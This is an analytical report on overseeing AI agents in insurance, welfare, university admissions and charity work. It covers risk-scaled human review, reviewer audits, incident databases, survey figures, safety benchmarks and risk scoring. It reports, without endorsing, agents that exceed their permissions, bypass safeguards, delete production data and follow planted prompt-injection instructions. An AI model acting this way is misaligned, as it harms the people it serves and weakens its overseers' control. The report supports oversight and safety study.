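An insurer with a claims agent could face the same argument if it promised in its policies that a person would make every decision to refuse a claim. The agent might make weak review harder to spot by writing a fluent, specific reason for each refusal, including those a handler approved without reading the file. The insurer would need a record of which documents the handler opened and for how long.

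### Review scaled to risk

The ten caseworkers could find more errors by checking fewer cases, if they chose the riskiest ones. At five minutes per case, they could check 840 recommendations a day. A random 840 would contain about 42 errors, and the caseworkers would find 34 of them if careful checks caught 80%. They would find the same number by rushing through all 5,000 at the testers' 13.6% detection rate. If the office could identify the riskiest 840 cases, and these contained half of all the errors, careful checks would find 100.

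Singapore's framework takes this approach. LatticeFlow AI lists high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user as reasons to require approval. Payments count as irreversible, so staff at the aid charity would have to approve every £40 gift if this list were applied literally. The charity might instead approve the first payment to each project and any payment over £500, then check a random 5% of the rest. The insurer could require a handler to approve any payment to newly changed bank details, which would have stopped the altered roof invoice. If nobody is available to approve an action, the agent should not take it.

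An organisation can also relax its checks as it learns how well an agent works. Suppose a clinic lets an agent prescribe acne creams from a short list. A doctor could approve every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients, review the agent's decisions after it makes them for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

As with the insurer's staged release, the first stage should reveal common faults before they hurt many people. But even if the doctor recognises every error, a fault that affects one patient in 500 has only an 18% chance of being found among the first 100 patients, and a 63% chance by the 500th. Later reviews can find such a fault only after the patient has received the prescription, which is easier to accept for a skin cream than for a blood thinner. The clinic should decide in advance how many errors would send it back to the previous stage.

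Organisations also have to check the reviewers. LatticeFlow AI includes audits of how often reviewers reject the agent's output (the override rate) and how long they take. Either measure can mislead. An override rate of 1% might mean that the agent is nearly always right or that reviewers aren't checking its output, and a ten-minute review may include time spent on something else.

Planting known errors gives a better estimate of how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose the insurer adds 40 invented claims with mistakes to its handlers' queue over a month, and the handlers catch 10. Their detection rate is about 25%, so if they also found 50 genuine errors, there were probably about 200 in total. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted mistakes resemble real ones, and the payment software has to block the invented claims in case a handler approves them.

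### What a reviewer can see in a single case

Some faults are invisible in a single case, however carefully someone reads it.

| Risk | Visible in one case | Needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | A payment above the limit | Small payments that add up to more than the limit |
| Algorithmic bias | An openly prejudiced reason | Unequal rates of flags, delays or document requests |
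| Privacy breach | A wrong recipient or needless detail in a draft email | Personal data in logs, web searches and messages between agents |
| System failure | A figure that differs from the invoice | One wrong rule applied to every claim |
| Transparency failure | A letter whose reason does not fit the file | Whether the stated reason actually influenced the agent |

LatticeFlow AI's list includes human approval among the controls for erroneous, unauthorised and biased actions, but not for data leaks or disruption to connected systems. Leaving it out seems right for disruption, since an agent can do serious damage in seconds. For data leaks, the omission is a little too pessimistic, because a reviewer can notice that a draft email is going to the wrong applicant. But the review also shows the applicant's details to one more person, so the reviewer should see only what the check requires.

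Approval is a weak remedy for bias. Suppose the benefits agent flags 6% of innocent claimants who moved house recently and 3% of those who didn't. A caseworker who handles only flagged cases never sees the people the agent did not flag, so she cannot work out either rate. Even if she corrects every wrong flag, innocent claimants who moved recently will still be twice as likely to be investigated. She also cannot catch overpayments that the agent missed.

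Someone therefore has to compare results across groups, using the logs and a random sample of unflagged cases. The comparison should include the reviewers' decisions. If claims handlers overturn 12% of the agent's objections to invoices from one district and 4% from another, the agent may be too harsh on the first district or the handlers too lenient. The insurer could find out which by having a second group of handlers review a sample of the invoices with the addresses and the agent's objections removed.

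## How the risks combine and how often they occur

One mistake by an agent can lead to a wrong decision, a privacy breach and a misleading record. A reviewer who looks at the end of a case may see only the last of several failures.

### One scanned file, two applicants

A school scans two pupils' transcripts into one file and sends it to a university where both have applied for engineering. The admissions agent is assessing the first pupil, who got 81 in mathematics, but it takes the mark from the second pupil's page, which shows 58. The course requires 70, so the agent recommends rejection. The admissions officer sees the mark and the recommendation, and rejects the first pupil without opening the file.

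The university also has the agent send its officers' decisions. The agent takes the email address from the second page too, so her classmate receives a letter with her name on it, saying her mark was too low even after an allowance for seven weeks of illness. She hears nothing, and when she phones in June, staff find "score 58, rejected, letter sent" in the log, which doesn't show the page or the address the agent used. They assume she is disputing a correct mark and ask her for a statement from her school. The course is full by the time someone opens the scan.

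Under the classification test, this is mainly a system failure, and secondarily a privacy breach and a transparency failure. A single barrier could have stopped each step.

| Step | Barrier | What would still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the wrong page | Software compares the name on each page with the applicant's | Nothing else in this chain |
| The officer rejects her | The officer opens the transcript before any rejection | Her offer would have gone to her classmate |
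| Her classmate gets the letter | The email tool accepts only the address on her own application | She would have been rejected, but would have known at once |
| Nobody finds the error in time | The log shows the source of each mark and the address on each email | The rejection and the privacy breach |

The name check is the best of these because it comes first. The address restriction would have protected her privacy, and she would also have seen the wrong mark while the course still had places.

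### Remedies that conflict

The name check needs her name, but a university might hide names from its agent to reduce bias. It can do both if ordinary software checks the pages before removing the names.

The letter is harder to fix because a specific reason helps an applicant challenge a mistake, but in this case it also revealed her illness to her classmate. An email saying only that a decision was ready, with the reasons available after logging in, would have disclosed much less, but applicants who rarely log in would learn their result later.

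Detailed logs create a similar conflict. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) warn in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the data security company Cyera, that an agent's prompts, plans and reasoning can be as sensitive as the records it opens. If the log kept a picture of every page, it would hold her classmate's transcript as well as her own. A page number and a file fingerprint would be enough to trace the error, as long as the university keeps the original scan.

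Human checks also compete for the same people's time. If officers spent two minutes opening the transcript before each of 6,000 rejections, the checks would take 200 hours. Without extra staff, officers would probably take some of that time from reading borderline essays, where they might have noticed the agent marking one group too harshly.

### Counting incidents

Entries in public incident databases, the obvious source on how often such things happen, are not all comparable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, where an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could. The OECD entry *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) qualifies as an incident because attackers were already using agents to exploit software flaws, which is a different problem from an organisation's own agent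 making a mistake.

Some entries in the monitor describe no particular event, so a count of entries would combine attacks with forecasts and surveys. OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) covers a security company's forecast. OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) covers a survey in which 32% of organisations had API-related breaches. The survey appears to be by Salt Security, which sells API and agent security.

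Cyera's collection is closer to what an insurer or university would want. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 records from September 2023 to May 2026, using the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, research, the security press and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 cases relevant to businesses. They highlight 188 of these as the most serious.

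The 188 are hard to interpret. In one place, Halamish and Tokarev describe them as cases where an AI system caused direct harm without an outside attacker, and in another as cases involving live company systems. Their three categories add up to 218, which matches neither total:

- 137 cases of real-world damage, made up of 65 deletions of data or code, 30 disruptions to services or vehicles, 23 silent corruptions of records and 19 financial losses
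- 59 cases of weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or agents acquiring extra privileges
- 22 exposures of data or secrets

Some individual cases also look doubtful. The disruptions include robotaxis that stopped in large numbers, but robotaxis are not AI agents in the sense used here. Three cases each involve a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop, so the same story may well appear more than once. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway recovered all of it.

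Cyera found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which it links to the spread of coding agents. More agents would produce more incidents even if each agent became safer. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its paper *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promotes the company's security product for agents.

A stricter count can be far smaller. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute logged 19 unsanctioned actions in 2026, including the PocketOS deletion.

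### What companies tell surveys

The share of organisations reporting at least one problem with AI agents ranges from 31% to 98% across surveys. The lowest figure is in The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), and the highest is in Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026). The figures in between come from surveys described by Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, and Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, and from surveys by Salt Security and the standards body BSI.

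| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataiku (The News International) | 685 chief information officers in eight countries | An agent broke company policy and affected the business or customers | 31% | Sells software for building and managing AI |
| Salt Security | 327 security professionals | A breach related to APIs, whether or not an agent caused it | 32% | Sells API and agent security |
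| EMA (Mascellino) | Enterprises | An agent acted beyond its intended scope | 65% | Sells technology research |
| BSI (Mills) | Businesses | Any AI failure in the past year | 75% | Sells standards and certification |
| ServiceNow (Kelly) | UK firms | An "agentic security incident" in the past year | 88% | Sells agents and tools to control them |
| Economist Enterprise | Large organisations | A "disruptive agent-related incident" | 98% | Supported by Rubrik, which sells data recovery and security |

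Much of the spread probably comes from the wording. An agent that crashed for an afternoon could count as disruptive, but it would not have broken company policy. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, which found "agent insider risk" at 95% of companies. That figure could include companies that have not had an incident.

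The same organisation can also get very different figures from similar questions. *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), which the agent security company Zenity commissioned, found that nearly half of organisations reported an agent-related security incident. Yet only 8% of respondents told the Cloud Security Alliance that their agents never exceed their intended permissions. Perhaps agents exceed their permissions in nearly all organisations, but only some organisations treat this as an incident.

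A company can report only what it notices. Just 16% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. Schwake (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Security is Here*, reports that 48.9% of organisations in Salt Security's survey could not monitor their agents. A company with good monitoring may therefore report more incidents than a careless one.

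This could partly explain why the British figure in Dataiku's survey, 53%, is so far above the global one. The British sample may also be small. According to MSP Channel's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*, an earlier Dataiku survey of 600 chief information officers included 75 from the UK. A sample of similar size would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

### Why these sources give no rate per task

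An insurer wants to know how many claims in every 10,000 will go wrong. Incident databases cannot provide this rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without a reported incident. Surveys count companies instead of tasks, so their results depend on how much work each company gives its agents. Suppose 98% of companies report an incident. If each company's agents completed 1,000 independent tasks, the error formula implies a rate of about one incident in 256 tasks. If they completed 100,000, the rate would be about one in 25,600. Companies in a survey where 31% reported incidents could even have more error-prone agents than those in a survey where 98% did, if they used their agents much less.

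Many companies could not say how many tasks their agents have completed. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 82% of enterprises had agents they did not know about. An insurer can still calculate an error rate for its own claims agent, because it knows how many claims the agent settled. If staff recheck 500 claims chosen at random and find six errors, the estimated error rate is 1.2%, and the true rate is probably between 0.4% and 2.6%.

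### Whether safety benchmarks agree

Benchmarks do have a known number of tasks, but their designers choose those tasks, as with the tempting situations in AuthorizationBench. Results on one benchmark may also be a poor guide to results on another.

In a May 2026 comparison, Li and colleagues tested 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet a target. The benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed no better than chance (Kendall's W was 0.10, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical). Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, with a score of 74%, but the safest on AgentDojo, where planted instructions succeeded 40% of the time.

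Some disagreement between the benchmarks is reasonable, because an agent can refuse a criminal's request and still fall for a planted instruction. Disagreement between two tests of prompt injection is harder to explain. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the planted instructions every time in AgentDojo and never in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues treat the AgentDojo results as genuine weaknesses, but a fault in the set-up or scoring also seems possible. If there was a fault, the true agreement among the four benchmarks might be higher than 0.10. InjecAgent also did little to rank the models, since ten of the 12 scored zero.

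Their wider review of 40 benchmarks found other gaps. Twenty-four measured only safety, so an agent that refused every task could look perfect. Only two weighted failures by severity, and nobody had systematically checked benchmark results against real incidents. A university choosing an admissions agent would therefore learn more from a test of the failure it fears than from a general safety ranking.

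### Missing cases of bias and opacity

These sources cover the five risks very unevenly. Unauthorised actions and system failures dominate the surveys and Cyera's cases, while privacy breaches appear less often. Neither Cyera nor Li and colleagues have a category for bias or for decisions made without notice or reasons. Li and colleagues' ten risk categories omit these partly because the researchers left out benchmarks that test only a model's text.

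Deleted data is easy to notice because it disappears at a particular moment, customers soon complain, and the founder may write about it online. Bias is noticeable only when someone compares many cases. Opacity is even harder to notice, because someone who doesn't know that an agent was involved has no reason to report it, and the organisation may not know either. Frontier Enterprise's *3 in 4 data leaders worry about trust in AI agent deployments* describes a 2025 survey for Dataiku in which 95% of 812 senior data executives lacked full visibility into how their AI made decisions.

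Under-reporting could easily reverse the order of the risks. If half of all deletions became public but only one in 200 cases of bias did, Cyera's 65 deletions would represent 130, while a single published case of bias would represent 200. Halamish and Tokarev believe data exposures are also under-reported, because companies often fix them quietly or never notice them.

### Scoring likelihood and impact

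Without reliable rates, organisations usually score risks by judgement. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out a way to do this for agents, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. An organisation lists an agent's components, design and capabilities, such as making payments or sending official messages. Staff then consider how each could fail (through the agent's own error, an attacker or a faulty tool) and what harm would follow. They score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and apply controls to risks that reach a minimum score on both scales.

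Khoo and colleagues score the risks of two invented agents. For an agent that researches topics on the web, they give prompt injection 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. Ten of the 38 possible risks meet the company's minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these call for 17 controls. For a coding agent, they give the deletion of a database 4 for likelihood but only 3 for impact, because the agent's apps run only in a staging environment. An impact score of 3 would have been far too low for PocketOS, whose agent was also working in staging.

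The following illustrative scores are for the risk that an agent sends personal data to the wrong person. Both agents misdirect one message in 10,000.

| | Claims agent | Donations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a year | 60,000 | 2,000 |
| Misdirected messages | Six a year | One every five years |
| Likelihood | 4 | 2 |
| Typical content | Home address and repair costs | A gift that may hint at illness or religion |
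| Impact | 3 | 4 |
| Needs controls if both minimums are 3 | Yes | No |

The charity's own rules would not require it to control the more damaging leak. It could avoid this by lowering the minimum likelihood for any risk that scores 4 or 5 for impact.

The insurer's score of 3 is also misleading, because it describes a typical misdirected letter. Suppose one misdirected letter in 1,000 gives a violent former partner someone's new address. At six misdirected letters a year, the insurer would expect this about once in 170 years and would probably ignore it. If 200 similar insurers used the same agent, it would happen about once a year among them. Scoring the worst credible outcome separately would at least make the insurer consider it.

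Scoring risks separately also hides failures with a common cause. If 1% of applications have a misread mark and 1% have a wrong email address, and the errors are unrelated, one application in 10,000 will have both. If every one of these errors occurs because a file contains two transcripts, and each such file causes both, the figure rises to one in 100. Khoo and colleagues warn that combinations of capabilities can create risks, but an organisation that scores each risk separately may still miss them.

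The person assigning the scores may not bear the harm. Khoo and colleagues justify the score of 4 for prompt injection partly by the damage to the company's reputation. A wrongful rejection does a university very little harm, because another student takes the place, but the applicant may lose a year. The university should therefore base its impact score on the harm to the applicant. The framework's hazard categories include biased decisions but not failure to give applicants notice or reasons, so staff would have to add those.

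### What 272 experts ranked highest

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used expert judgement on a much larger scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants, from 37 countries, completed up to three rounds in late 2025. They considered 24 risks from AI in general, not only from agents.

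For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic harm, meant something like more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion. These five risks ranked highest if organisations and governments took no additional measures:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm |
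|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are too close for their order to mean much. The probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a study like this may be unusually worried.

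The experts were judging harm to whole societies, so their findings do not imply that bias and privacy matter less to an insurer or welfare office. A welfare office can seriously harm its claimants without causing anything close to a million deaths. The ratings by sector are more useful to such organisations. Experts considered finance and insurance highly vulnerable to fraud, security weaknesses and system failures, and health care highly vulnerable to privacy loss and discrimination.

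They also judged AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. Similarly, the rejected applicant could not have checked which page the agent read, and the people who could have checked stood to lose less than she did.
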